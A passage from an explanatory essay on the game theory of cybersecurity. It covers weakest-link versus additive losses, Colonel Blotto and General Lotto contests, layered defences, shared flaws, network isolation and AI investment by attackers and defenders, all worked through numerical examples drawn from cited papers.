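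Real targets may fall somewhere in between. If the same guard team watches all four and is either alert or careless that night, the four outcomes will tend to be the same. With spending unchanged, perfect dependence would reduce the chance of a breach from 52 to 17 per cent, and the attacker would have no reason to pay for four attacks. In the auction contest, the only randomness comes from the players' own choices, and the defender can deliberately coordinate its draws.

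#### Separate payment for each target

In the model, the defender pays separately to protect each target, but some measures protect all of them at once. Kovenock and Roberson's survey of conflicts on several battlefields calls these infrastructure investments and gives the example of a high-tech command centre. They are good value for a weakest-link defender, who wants equal cover on every target anyway. If one unit of spending in the auction example bought a unit of cover on each of the four targets, the cost of adding a unit of cover to all four would fall from 4 to 1. The defender's payoff would rise from 40 to 160, and the attacker would attack only 20 per cent of the time.

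Defences may also work against some attacks and not others. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, treat the n targets as types of attack, such as phishing and malware, any one of which can compromise the system. As in any General Lotto game, each side has to keep to its fixed budgets only on average. Suppose the attacker has 9 units for phishing and 1 for malware, while the defender has 10 units of each of two defences. If each defence stops only one type of attack, their formula gives the defender a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a breach. If both defences work equally well against both types, the defender can move most of its effort to phishing, and its chance rises to 60 per cent.

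#### An all-or-nothing prize

The defender struggles mainly because losing one target is as bad as losing all four. Kovenock and Roberson's survey shows that if the values of the targets simply add up, and the cost of contesting each target doesn't depend on spending elsewhere, the players can treat each target as a separate contest. Suppose each of the four targets is worth 50 to the defender and 10 to the attacker. The total prizes are still 200 and 40, and in lottery contests the defender still holds each target 83 per cent of the time. But it now keeps 3.3 of the four on average, and its expected payoff is 139 instead of 32. Adding more targets of this kind would not bring the defender closer to giving up.

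Networks valued for their links fall between these extremes. In *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023) assume that the defender keeps a link only by holding the nodes at both ends, and tries to keep as many links as possible. Each link is then a small weakest-link system, but losses add up across links. They solve the game exactly for bipartite networks, whose nodes form two groups with links only between the groups, and find that the payoffs don't depend on the pattern of links. Their bounds and simulations for other networks suggest that more connected ones are easier to defend.

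### When attacks become cheaper

Kovenock and colleagues note that halving the attacker's cost per unit of force has the same effect on behaviour as doubling its prize. An attacker who wins 40 and pays 0.50 per unit faces the same choices as one who wins 80 and pays 1, but with every amount halved. The higher-prize rounds in their experiment therefore also test the effect of cheaper attacks. When the prize doubled, the attackers' success rate rose from 51 to 68 per cent in lottery contests and from 33 to 68 per cent in auction contests.

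The next table continues the calculation for four targets, with the defender's prize at 200, the attacker's at 40, and the defender's cost fixed at 1.

| Attacker's cost per unit | Lottery: defender fights | Lottery: chance of a breach | Auction: defender fights | Auction: chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 52% | 100% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 83% | 74% | 63% | 69% |
| 1/4 | 42% | 87% | 31% | 84% |
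| 1/10 | 17% | 95% | 13% | 94% |

Each side's strategy keeps the same basic form. In auction contests, the attacker still strikes only one target, because a second attack would add less than it costs. This holds at any cost above zero, but if force were free, the attacker would have no reason not to attack the other targets too. In lottery contests, the attacker still strikes every target. In both types of contest, the defender covers either all the targets or none.

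In the auction example, the attacker refrains from attacking 20 per cent of the time when a unit costs 1, but always attacks when the cost is below 0.80. The defender's profit also disappears at a cost of 0.80, or at 0.60 with lottery contests.

After that, further falls in the attacker's cost do not make attacks more forceful. The attacker's average force stays at 25 units in the auction contest and at 5.3 units per target in the lottery contest. The only change is that the defender gives up more often, so the chance of a breach rises from about 70 per cent towards 100. An observer who measured only the strength of attacks would miss this rise.

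Cheaper attacks also reduce the number of targets a defender can afford to protect all the time. With the original prizes and costs, the limit is five targets in auction contests and six in lottery contests. Halving the attacker's cost lowers these limits to two and three. The survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a similar limit for opponents with fixed average budgets, with the chance of a breach exceeding 50 per cent once the defender's budget is less than n times the attacker's.

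These limits depend on the attacker's cost relative to the defender's. If both costs fall by half, each side buys twice as much force for the same money and the chance of a breach doesn't change. If only the attacker's cost halves and the defender cannot cut its own, the defender can restore the original odds by halving its exposure, at least in the auction contest. With four targets, that means removing two or giving each of the four a backup that the attacker must defeat separately.

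## Contests in which damage adds up across targets

Suppose a company has 100 equally valuable servers, and an attack breaches each one independently with a probability of 1 per cent. If each server holds the records of different customers, the company's expected loss is 1 per cent of the total value. If any one server gives access to everything, the company loses everything unless all 100 withstand the attack, so the probability of total loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

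To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the company would have to cut each server's risk a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. When losses add up, the original defences already make heavy losses rare, with only about a 0.3 per cent chance that five or more servers are breached.

These figures take the risk at each server as given. A real attacker chooses where to strike, and the defender prepares for that choice.

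### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

In the Colonel Blotto game, two sides each divide a fixed budget among several targets. Whichever side spends more on a target wins it, and each side's payoff is the total value of the targets it wins. The French mathematician Émile Borel published the first version in 1921. Unlike in the contests of the previous section, leftover money is worthless in this game, so a strong defence cannot deter the attacker from spending its budget.

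Predictable choices do badly here too, so both sides have to randomise. Suppose each side has 6 units to divide among three equal targets. A defender who puts 2 on each loses two targets to an attacker who puts 3 on each of two. A defender who foresaw that attack could hold two targets by putting 4 on one of the attacked targets and 2 on the one the attacker ignores.

The game is much easier to solve if each budget has to hold only on average, so that a side can spend heavily on one occasion and little on others. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, introduced this version under the name General Lotto and solved it for whole-number amounts. When amounts can take any value, a defender with budget X facing an attacker with budget Y keeps this share of the total value in equilibrium:

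1 − Y/(2X) if X is at least Y

X/(2Y) if X is less than Y

A defender with a budget of 10 keeps 90 per cent against an attacker with a budget of 2. With equal budgets the defender keeps half, and with the budgets reversed it keeps 10 per cent.

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) sets out strategies that lead to these shares. Suppose there are five equal targets, and the defender has a budget of 10 and the attacker 2. The defender spends a random amount between 0 and 4 on each target, with all amounts equally likely, so it spends an average of 2 per target, or 10 in total. The attacker ignores each target 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses an amount in the same way, so it spends an average of 0.4 per target, or 2 in total. Half of the attacks succeed, so each target falls 10 per cent of the time.

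Neither side can improve on this. An attacker who spends y on a target, up to 4, wins it with probability y/4. Each target is a fifth of the total value, so each unit of attack captures an expected 5 per cent of the total, wherever the attacker spends it. Two units capture an expected 10 per cent. The defender would keep an expected 80 per cent if it spent nothing, and each unit it spends, up to 4 per target, adds 1 percentage point.

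With 20 targets, the range shrinks to between 0 and 1. A unit of attack is four times as effective against any one target, but each target is worth a quarter as much, so the unit still captures 5 per cent of the total. The number of targets therefore does not affect the share. Unequal values do not affect it either, because both sides allocate resources to each target in proportion to its value.

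### The same breaches counted two ways

If one breach is fatal, the defender's chance of keeping the system safe is

1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

X/(2nY) if X is less than nY

This is the General Lotto formula with nY in place of Y, so the defender does as well as it would if losses added up and the attacker had n times the budget. The table gives the results for budgets of 10 and 2.

| Targets | Losses add up: share of value kept | One breach is fatal: chance of survival | Budget needed for a 0.90 chance of survival |
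|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.125 | 200 |

With five targets, the figures of 0.90 and 0.50 can describe the same fighting. In the weakest-link equilibrium, the defender draws one amount between 0 and 4 and spends it on each of the five targets. The attacker picks one target at random and spends between 0 and 4 there. Each target faces an attack 20 per cent of the time, as before, and half the attacks succeed. The defender therefore loses one target half the time, which means an expected loss of 10 per cent if values add up, or a 50 per cent chance of disaster if one loss is fatal.

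When losses add up, the expected result depends only on the amount of effort at each target, so the attacker can strike several targets at once or one at a time. When one breach is enough, the combination of choices also matters. If the attacker and defender each decide separately for each of the five targets, the chance of at least one breach is 41 per cent. Striking a single target raises this to 50 per cent, because the attacker no longer wastes effort on breaches beyond the first.

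With 20 targets, the defender spends something on every target if losses add up. If one breach is fatal, it leaves all 20 unprotected 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise it spends between 0 and 4 on each, for an average total of 40, four times its budget. The attacker always attacks exactly one target, and the defender survives half the time when it has any protection.

If the attacker's budget doubles to 4, the defender's share in the additive case falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A weakest-link system's chance of survival falls from 0.50 to 0.25 with five targets and from 0.125 to 0.06 with 20. The defender can restore the original figure in each case by doubling its budget, but holding 0.90 against the stronger attacker requires a budget of 20 units in the additive case and 400 in a weakest-link system of 20 targets.

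### Several ways into each target

Many real systems combine the two rules. A firm's offices may hold separate assets, so losses add up across offices, but an intruder can enter each office by any of several routes. *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden, 2025) solves such a model. Each type of attack, such as malware or social engineering (tricking employees), needs its own defence, and any one type can capture a target. The defender's share follows the General Lotto formula, with the ratio Y/X replaced by the sum of the ratios for all the types, Y₁/X₁ + Y₂/X₂ + ….

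Suppose the defender has 10 units of defence against each type of attack and the attacker has 2 units of each type. The defender keeps 90 per cent of the value if there is one type of attack, 70 per cent if there are three and 50 per cent if there are five. The number of offices still makes no difference. In equilibrium the attacker uses at most one type of attack on any office, while the defender gives each office it protects some defence against every type.

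Both sides can also choose how much to buy. Suppose the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and a unit costs the defender a fifth of what it costs the attacker. With one type of attack, each side spends 10 per cent of the total value, and the defender keeps 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after its spending. With three types, each side spends 30 per cent, and the defender keeps 70 per cent, or 40 per cent after its spending. The payoffs in the paper's theorem leave out the defender's spending, so they would be 90 and 70 per cent here. If the attacker's costs are halved in the one-type case, the defender's net result falls from 80 to 60 per cent, half through extra losses and half through extra spending.

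Defences that work against more than one type of attack reduce these losses. In the earlier example, the attacker has 9 units for phishing and 1 for malware, and the defender has 10 units of each of two defences. Under the formula of Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, making both defences flexible raises the defender's chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent. The best division is 15 units against phishing and 5 against malware, in proportion to the square roots of the attacker's budgets. The defender needs only one flexible defence to achieve this, because it can keep 10 units on phishing and split the 10 flexible units equally between phishing and malware. Even if the flexible defence were only 80 per cent as effective against phishing as the dedicated one, the chance of survival would be 58 per cent.

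Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove their formula for two types of attack when one defence is specialised and the other flexible. In a numerical test with five types, their upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance differed by less than one part in ten million, so the formula probably holds more widely.

### Attackers who can reach only one target at a time

In General Lotto, an attacker can spread its budget over every target at once, but a small group may be able to work on only one. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) calculates how much this restriction helps a defender whose losses add up. Its example has three targets that hold a half, a third and a sixth of the total value.

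| Attacker's budget, if the defender's is 1 | Share kept: attacker can strike everywhere | Share kept: attacker can strike one target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The restriction matters most when the attacker is strong, because an attacker who can take only one target can never capture more than half of the value. In their calculations, a weak attacker most often strikes the least valuable target, since the defender guards it most lightly, while a strong attacker strikes only the most valuable one.

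The same restriction would not help the defender in a weakest-link system, because the attacker's best strategy there is already to strike only one target. An attacker who becomes able to strike many targets at once is therefore more dangerous mainly where losses add up.

### Defences the attacker can see

The defender's 90 per cent share also depends on secrecy. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* covers a version in which the defender places some resources publicly before the contest. If all 10 units are public, the defender's best plan is to divide them in proportion to the targets' values. The attacker then uses just enough to beat the defence at each target it chooses, and captures 20 per cent of the value with its 2 units instead of 10 per cent.

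Combining public units with a reserve works almost as well as complete secrecy. The defender keeps 89 per cent with 5 units in public and 5 in reserve, and 86 per cent with only 1 in reserve.

### Two defenders and one attacker

Losses can also add up across organisations that defend themselves separately. The survey describes an attacker who sees two defenders' budgets and then divides its own budget between them. Each defender cares only about its own targets, yet one may gain by giving part of its budget to the other.

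Suppose two defenders have budgets of 9.8 and 0.2, each has targets worth 1 in total, and the attacker has a budget of 20. The attacker does best by sending 17.5 against the stronger defender and 2.5 against the weaker, and the defenders keep 0.28 and 0.04. If the stronger defender first gives 0.8 to the weaker, the budgets become 9 and 1. The attacker then sends 15 and 5, and the defenders keep 0.30 and 0.10.

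Both defenders gain because the weaker one had been so easy to beat that the attacker would have captured almost nothing more by sending extra force there. Once the weaker defender can resist, the attacker moves force to it from its neighbour. The motive differs from the one on Anarchia, where a richer citizen pays for a poorer one's dike because both depend on it. Here neither defender's security protects the other. A defender who simply throws away part of its budget never gains.

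### When budgets are fixed

In General Lotto, an attacker with an average budget of 2 can sometimes spend 10 or 20. The game therefore suits an attacker who can save up for a large operation better than a gang with a fixed number of members. The original Colonel Blotto game, in which neither side can ever exceed its budget, is a better model for the gang.

Bichler and Ghosh use the condition that General Lotto strategies also work with fixed budgets if and only if no target's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger. With budgets of 10 and 2, the limit is a tenth, so if the targets are equal in value, there must be at least ten. For fewer than ten targets, a formula in Roberson's *Errata* (2010), which corrects a 2006 paper on the game, gives the following shares, except in the five-target case.

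| Equal targets | Share kept with fixed budgets of 10 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.91 |
| 10 or more | 0.90 |

With five targets, the defender can put 2 on each, which matches the attacker's whole budget at every target. If the defender wins ties, it keeps them all. The number of targets therefore matters when there are few of them and budgets are fixed. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010), both sides can add battlefields before the contest. A side that is weak enough does so to spread its opponent's resources more thinly, but the stronger side never does.

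Fixed budgets make an even greater difference when one breach is fatal. Under fixed budgets, the defender with 10 units and five targets is certain to survive, instead of having a 50 per cent chance. With 20 targets, 40 units would guarantee safety, whereas 200 units give only a 90 per cent chance if the attacker can save up. In that equilibrium, the attacker does nothing 80 per cent of the time and otherwise spends up to 20 units on one target. The n-times-budget result overstates the budget needed for defence against an attacker who cannot concentrate its resources over time.

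### Comparing a share with a chance

Keeping 90 per cent of the value on average and having a 90 per cent chance of keeping all of it give the same expected loss, but the risks differ. If 100 equal targets each fall independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the owner loses between 4 and 16 of them about 97 per cent of the time. The owner of a weakest-link system loses everything 10 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. Someone who could not recover from a total loss would prefer the system with 100 separate targets.

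Additive losses need not be this steady, however, because the General Lotto formula determines only the average loss. If all the attacks came on the same day and succeeded or failed together, the owner of the 100 targets would also face a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

Both formulas also assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, allow the two sides to value targets differently, as a company and a thief might value the same customer records. The additive game can then have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the budgets and values alone no longer determine how much the defender keeps.

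The comparison so far has also held total value fixed, as when a company spreads the same records over more servers. But a company that opens new sites usually adds to the total. Suppose each target is worth 1 and the average budgets stay at 10 and 2.

| Targets | Total value | Expected value kept: losses add up | Expected value kept: one breach is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
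| 20 | 20 | 18 | 2.5 |

Where losses add up, each new target adds 0.9 to what the defender can expect to keep. In the weakest-link system, targets beyond the fifth add nothing, because the extra value exactly offsets the lower chance of survival. Both results would be worse if the larger prize attracted an attacker with a larger budget.

The total value at stake can matter more than whether losses add up or one breach exposes everything. Suppose a set of accounts, in which losses add up, is worth 1,000. A company worth 50 has 20 servers, and a breach of any one would expose everything. If the defender has a budget of 10 and the attacker a budget of 2 in each contest, the expected loss is 100 for the accounts. The company has an 87.5 per cent chance of losing everything, but its expected loss is about 44. At these budgets, the expected loss is larger for the accounts when they are worth more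 than 8.75 times as much as the company.

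## Layered defences, redundancy and shared flaws

In the contests so far, each target is won or lost in a single struggle. Someone breaking into a company's network usually has to win several in a row, such as getting an email past the spam filter, running a program that the antivirus software doesn't block, and obtaining an administrator's password. The company usually has several such routes to guard.

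### "The attacker needs to succeed only once"

People who work in computer security often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. The saying assumes that any entry point will do, that getting in achieves the attacker's goal, that attempts take few resources, and that failed attempts carry no penalty.

The first premise suits a criminal who will accept any computer, but not a thief who needs the one server that holds a company's designs. The second premise holds on some networks. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepts that in most places one captured machine soon leads to the others. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information on websites. Users of these sites had direct access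 to servers that held everybody's data, so attackers faced few further defences. On other networks, entry is only the first step, and an attacker who wants to stay inside has to break in again after each expulsion.

Bejtlich answers the saying by arguing that the intruder has a dilemma too. An intruder leaves many traces, and the defender needs to notice only one of them to start responding, so detection is a best-shot problem for the defender. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each one, the intruder completes all ten unnoticed only about 11 per cent of the time.

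The reply holds only if the defender can see the intruder's traces and somebody acts on them before the intruder has finished. Bejtlich points out that security teams often can't arrange to see the traces because they don't own the computers. If they can monitor only five of the ten steps, the intruder's chance rises to 33 per cent.

Lohn reviews nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, without trying to decide which side has the overall advantage. One argument for the attackers' side is that "attackers only need one success", and one for the defenders' side is that "attackers must penetrate all defenses". Both can be true of the same network, because an attacker has to get past every defence in a given campaign but may need only one campaign to work.

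### Any path, every step

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry body, calls this structure "OR-of-ANDs". An attack succeeds if any path works, and a path works only if every step on it does. If b is the chance of getting past a layer, and the layers and paths are independent, then

Chance that a path works = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × …

Chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − chance for path 1) × (1 − chance for path 2) × …

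Three layers that each independently stop 90 per cent of attempts let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attempt in 1,000. If an attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 paths protected this way, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent. A fourth such layer on every path would reduce this to about 1 per cent.

Paths are rarely equal, however. In another of the paper's examples, which uses illustrative numbers, a direct attack on a company's database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. An attacker can also go through a developer's computer by getting past email security (a 1 per cent chance), getting past the computer's own protection (5 per cent) and using a stored password (90 per cent). This path has a 0.045 per cent chance of success and accounts for almost all the risk. More protection on the direct path would barely reduce the total risk, whereas cutting the password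 step's chance of success from 90 to 9 per cent would reduce it by about 90 per cent.

Repeated attempts on one path have the same effect as extra paths. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, writes the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through n layers as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance of getting past one layer. With three layers that each stop 90 per cent, 1,000 attempts succeed with a probability of about 63 per cent. Four layers reduce this to 9.5 per cent and five to 1 per cent. As long as the risk is small, one more layer of this quality cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts.

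These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Lohn argues that today's mass attacks on a given target mostly all fail or all succeed, because worms and networks of captured computers repeat the same technique. A thousand copies of one attempt have about the same chance of success as a single copy, 0.1 per cent. AI agents that devised a different approach each time would come closer to making 1,000 independent attempts, so the danger depends on how varied the attempts are as well as how many there are.

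Penalties for failure also reduce the attacker's chance of success. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. Each attempt is then about ten times as likely to end in exposure as in success, so the attacker's overall chance of success never rises above about 9 per cent, however many attempts it has time to make.

#### Attackers who learn, and attackers who hurry

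An attacker may also keep its progress. In one of Lohn's models, a broken layer stays broken unless the defender notices the attacker and repairs everything. Suppose there are 15 layers, each attempt on a layer has a 5 per cent chance of working, and each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the attacker. Lohn calculates that the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers causes a breach is below 5 per cent.

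That figure is far too low, because the formula uses the average number of failures, 19 per layer, for every attacker. The attackers who get through are mostly the lucky ones who fail less often. Under the same assumptions, an attacker beats a layer before being noticed 51 per cent of the time, and beats all 15 about once in 22,000 campaigns. With 100,000 attackers, a breach is about 99 per cent likely. The defender would need 22 layers to bring the risk below 5 per cent. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since one more layer would roughly make up for twice as many attackers.

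The relative speed of attacker and defender matters more than the number of attacks. In a model where layers only delay the attacker, suppose the defender takes as long, on average, to notice an intruder as the intruder takes to break a layer. Keeping the chance that any of a million attacks succeeds to 0.1 per cent takes 21 layers, and for a billion attacks it takes 28. If intruders become twice as fast and the defender doesn't, a million attacks require 42 layers. If both become twice as fast, each attack has the same chance of success as before, although more attacks fit into a year.

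### Attackers who change route

An intruder can switch routes after a failed attempt. In an example from *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026), the first attempt on one route has an 80 per cent chance of working and the second has 60 per cent, while another route offers 70 per cent. Trying the first route once and then switching gives a 94 per cent chance of success within two attempts, compared with 92 per cent for staying. The gain is small here, but Ling and colleagues prove that a defence designed without considering such switches can do arbitrarily worse than one that accounts for them.

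Their network consists of separate chains of defences, but *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the analysis to a much larger family of attack graphs, which are maps of the steps that lead from an entry point to a target. A series-parallel graph is built by repeatedly joining smaller pieces either end to end, where the attacker needs all of them, or side by side, where the attacker needs only one. In this model, the attacker wants to reach the target as soon as possible. Repeated failures never make a step easier, and the step locks after a fixed number of failures.

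Tan and colleagues prove that the best attacker can give each available step a priority and always try the step with the highest one. The priority measures how good an outside alternative would have to be before the attacker preferred it to that step. It depends on past failures at the step and on what lies beyond it, but not on progress along the alternative routes. A defender can therefore calculate the worst attack without listing every possible plan. On their test networks, the method took less than 15 seconds, while a standard solver did not finish within 15 minutes.

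One example shows why an attack graph should not be reduced to separate paths. A slow route always works and takes 2.5 units of time. Another route begins with a step that always works and takes 1 unit. This step opens 20 further steps, each of which takes 0.1 units and works 10 per cent of the time. The attacker's payoff for success after time T is e^(−T), so the slow route is worth 0.0821. Starting with the shared step is worth 0.1769, because the attacker completes it once and can then try all 20 continuations. Someone who drew these as 20 separate routes, each with its own first step, would wrongly conclude that the attacker should take the slow route.

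A shared step can also help the defender. Suppose there are 20 routes, each with two steps that each succeed 10 per cent of the time. If all the steps are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 18 per cent. If every route begins with the same step, the chance is only 8.8 per cent, and the defender can cut it to 0.9 per cent by reducing that step's success rate to 1 per cent. Dependence between routes lowers the chance that any of them works, but dependence between the layers on one route makes that route more likely to work, because an attacker who beats one layer is then more likely to beat the rest.

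The priority rule has a limit. Tan and colleagues show that finding the best attack becomes weakly NP-hard if the graph also includes stages at which the attacker needs several things and can get them in any order. No known method can then find the best attack efficiently in every case. *The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that even an optimised defence is vulnerable if it never changes. The paper's adaptive attacker consistently found efficient detours around fixed defences.

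### A flaw that all the layers share

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the layers share a flaw that lets the attacker through all of them at once. Security products from one supplier might contain the same faulty code, or one administrator's password might switch off every layer. The table shows the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds, if the attempts are otherwise independent and each layer stops 90 per cent.

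| Layers | No shared flaw | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 5.0% |

Adding layers can't bring the risk below 5 per cent, because all the layers fail when the shared flaw is present. With five layers, the risk is 5.9 per cent. Adding a sixth reduces it to 5.1 per cent, while halving the chance of a shared flaw instead reduces it to 3.5 per cent.

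Lohn's review distinguishes two sources of such flaws. Some weaknesses recur because developers copy the same code, for example from a popular instruction website. Others affect many systems because they all rely on one component, as with the flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. An AI system that writes a large share of the world's code could repeat a weakness more often than any human programmer. But Lohn suggests that developers could instruct AI systems to vary their designs, which would be hard to arrange among human programmers.

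Whether using different products improves security depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose two security products each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If an attacker has to get through two layers, using a different product for each reduces the chance that both are flawed from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. But if the attacker needs to get through only one of two entrances, using a different product for each raises the chance that at least one is flawed from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

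### Systems that survive a few losses

Many systems can lose some of their parts and keep working. A database kept on five servers may need any three of them to agree, so it fails when three fall. In general, a threshold system fails once k of its n targets fall. The weakest-link rule is the case where k is 1, and best shot is the case where k equals n.

Strategic play in such systems is hard to analyse. For contests in which a side needs a majority of the targets, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that researchers have found exact equilibrium strategies only for three targets. But the chance of failure is easy to calculate if the risk at each target is given. The next table returns to the 100 targets that each have a 1 per cent chance of falling, then adds a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that brings down all of them.

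| Targets that must fall (k) | Independent failures | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 2 | 26% | 30% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

The shared flaw makes failure about 16 times as likely at a threshold of five, but it hardly matters at a threshold of one, where independent breaches already make failure likely. A designer who tests each target separately could therefore greatly overestimate the safety gained from redundancy.

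### Separate networks and backups

A defender can sometimes change how losses combine. Suppose the 100 targets are servers, and an intruder who breaches one can reach every other server on the same network. Dividing the network limits how many servers the intruder can reach, though it doesn't prevent the first breach.

| Layout | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of servers lost | Chance of losing all 100 |
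|---|---|---|---|
| One network of 100 | 63% | 63 | 63% |
| Ten networks of 10 | 63% | 9.6 | below one in a billion |
| 100 separate servers | 63% | 1 | practically 0 |

Each of the ten smaller networks is still a weakest-link system, but losses now add up across them. Complete separation would make all losses additive, but most organisations can't go that far because their computers have to exchange information.

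The Cloud Security Alliance recommends isolation partly because it removes many connections. If 100 servers can all connect to each other, there are 4,950 possible connections. Splitting the servers into ten groups of ten, with one connection between each pair of groups, leaves 495. An intruder could still use those, so the figures in the table depend on the defender being able to block attacks across them.

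Groups that look separate on a diagram may be connected in practice. The Alliance warns that forgotten exceptions can reopen a route, and that blocking a network connection may not stop access through an account. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one overlooked account opens all ten groups, the average loss rises from 9.6 to 12 servers and the chance of losing everything rises to 3.2 per cent. Isolation is also expensive, because old programs often rely on every computer being able to reach every other.

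Backups can reduce the loss from an attack, but they don't stop the attack from spreading. A company that loses all its files may have to close, but one with usable copies can pay to restore each affected server. This turns an all-or-nothing loss into a cost that grows with the number of servers affected. The copies have to be out of the intruder's reach, since an attack can destroy a backup on the same network along with the original. Backups also can't make stolen information secret again.

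Lohn's review lists paper ballots and manual controls as other ways to limit the damage from a digital attack. Such fallbacks work only while people can still use them. A self-driving car with no steering wheel has no manual mode, and operators who never practise manual control may lose the skill.

### AI spending and correlated signals

Defenders can also connect their separate defences by sharing information between them, so that an attack on one helps them recognise an attack on another. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies this in a model where an attacker and a defender both spend on AI. The chance of a breach at one attack surface, meaning a place where an intruder might get in, is

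q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach if neither side uses AI, and h measures how much AI strengthens the attack. The defender's AI investment is d, and s measures the threat information available to the defender. The effectiveness of the defender's AI, δ, falls as the attacker invests more, which is the "adversarial discount" of the title.

Suppose q₀ is 20 per cent and the defender's AI makes δds equal to 3. The chance of a breach falls to 5.9 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, and to 17 per cent if that AI also halves the effectiveness of the defence, in which case the defender has lost most of what it gained.

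The more the defender spends, the more the attacker can undermine. Bono compares the effect of slightly more attacking AI with that of slightly more defensive AI, and shows that the ratio shifts in the attacker's favour as the defender invests more. This need not lead to an endless race. Under certain conditions on how quickly δ falls, the model has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, and if that is its only equilibrium, both sides reach it by gradual adjustment from any starting point. Where the discount is small, a strong enough defence can make attacking with AI unprofitable.

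The paper's main result concerns N surfaces. In its benchmark case, the defender's capacity to process threat information is fixed, so each surface gets only s/N. If signals from one surface also help at the others, each surface effectively has

(s/N) × [1 + γ(N − 1)]

where γ, the degree of correlation, runs from 0 to 1. When γ is 1, this equals s however many surfaces there are. The number of surfaces then drops out of Bono's ratio at the starting point, before either side has invested in AI. Bono concludes that full correlation completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces to attack.

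That conclusion applies to the ratio but not to the chance of a breach. The table uses the same defence as before, against an attacker without AI, and counts a breach of any surface as a failure.

| Surfaces | Correlation (γ) | Chance of a breach at each surface | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 16% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8.6% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.9% | 45% |
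| 100 | 1 | 5.9% | 99.8% |

Correlated signals help a great deal with ten surfaces, but they don't remove the weakest-link problem. In Bono's analysis, the breach rate still grows with the number of surfaces. The model also includes no cost for correlating signals. In practice, a central system that collects every warning costs money, and it becomes a shared flaw if an intruder can disable it.

Bono also argues that complex attacks across several surfaces leave more signals to connect, so good correlation of those signals should push attackers towards simpler methods. The formal result assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile without correlation and stop being worthwhile with enough of it, so it shows little more than that a turning point exists between the two. Attackers with a lot to gain would probably change their methods and keep attacking.

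According to Bono, when there are many defenders, companies may spend too much on their own protection, because part of the benefit comes from sending attackers elsewhere. They may also spend too little on sharing warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others. Bono argues for this by analogy and does not derive it from the model. The weakest-target game supports the claim about overspending, since heavy protection in that game leaves the group no better off.

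## Finding software flaws and installing the fixes

A flaw in a widely used program puts everyone who runs it at risk. To remove the risk, somebody has to find the flaw, the developers have to release a fix (a patch), and users have to install it. These steps follow different aggregation rules.

Finding a single flaw is close to a best-shot problem. If fifty teams search a web browser and one of them reports a flaw, every user can benefit from the patch, and a second report of the same flaw adds nothing. Each team is therefore tempted to free ride on the others. Many companies give outsiders a reason to look by paying a "bug bounty" for each valid report. But a program with 100 flaws is a weakest-link system, because an attacker may need only the one that nobody found.

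Developers also need to write each patch only once, but usually only they can release it. The person who looks after an open-source project, called its maintainer, is often a volunteer. If the maintainer is overworked, even a thousand people looking for flaws can't make up for it.

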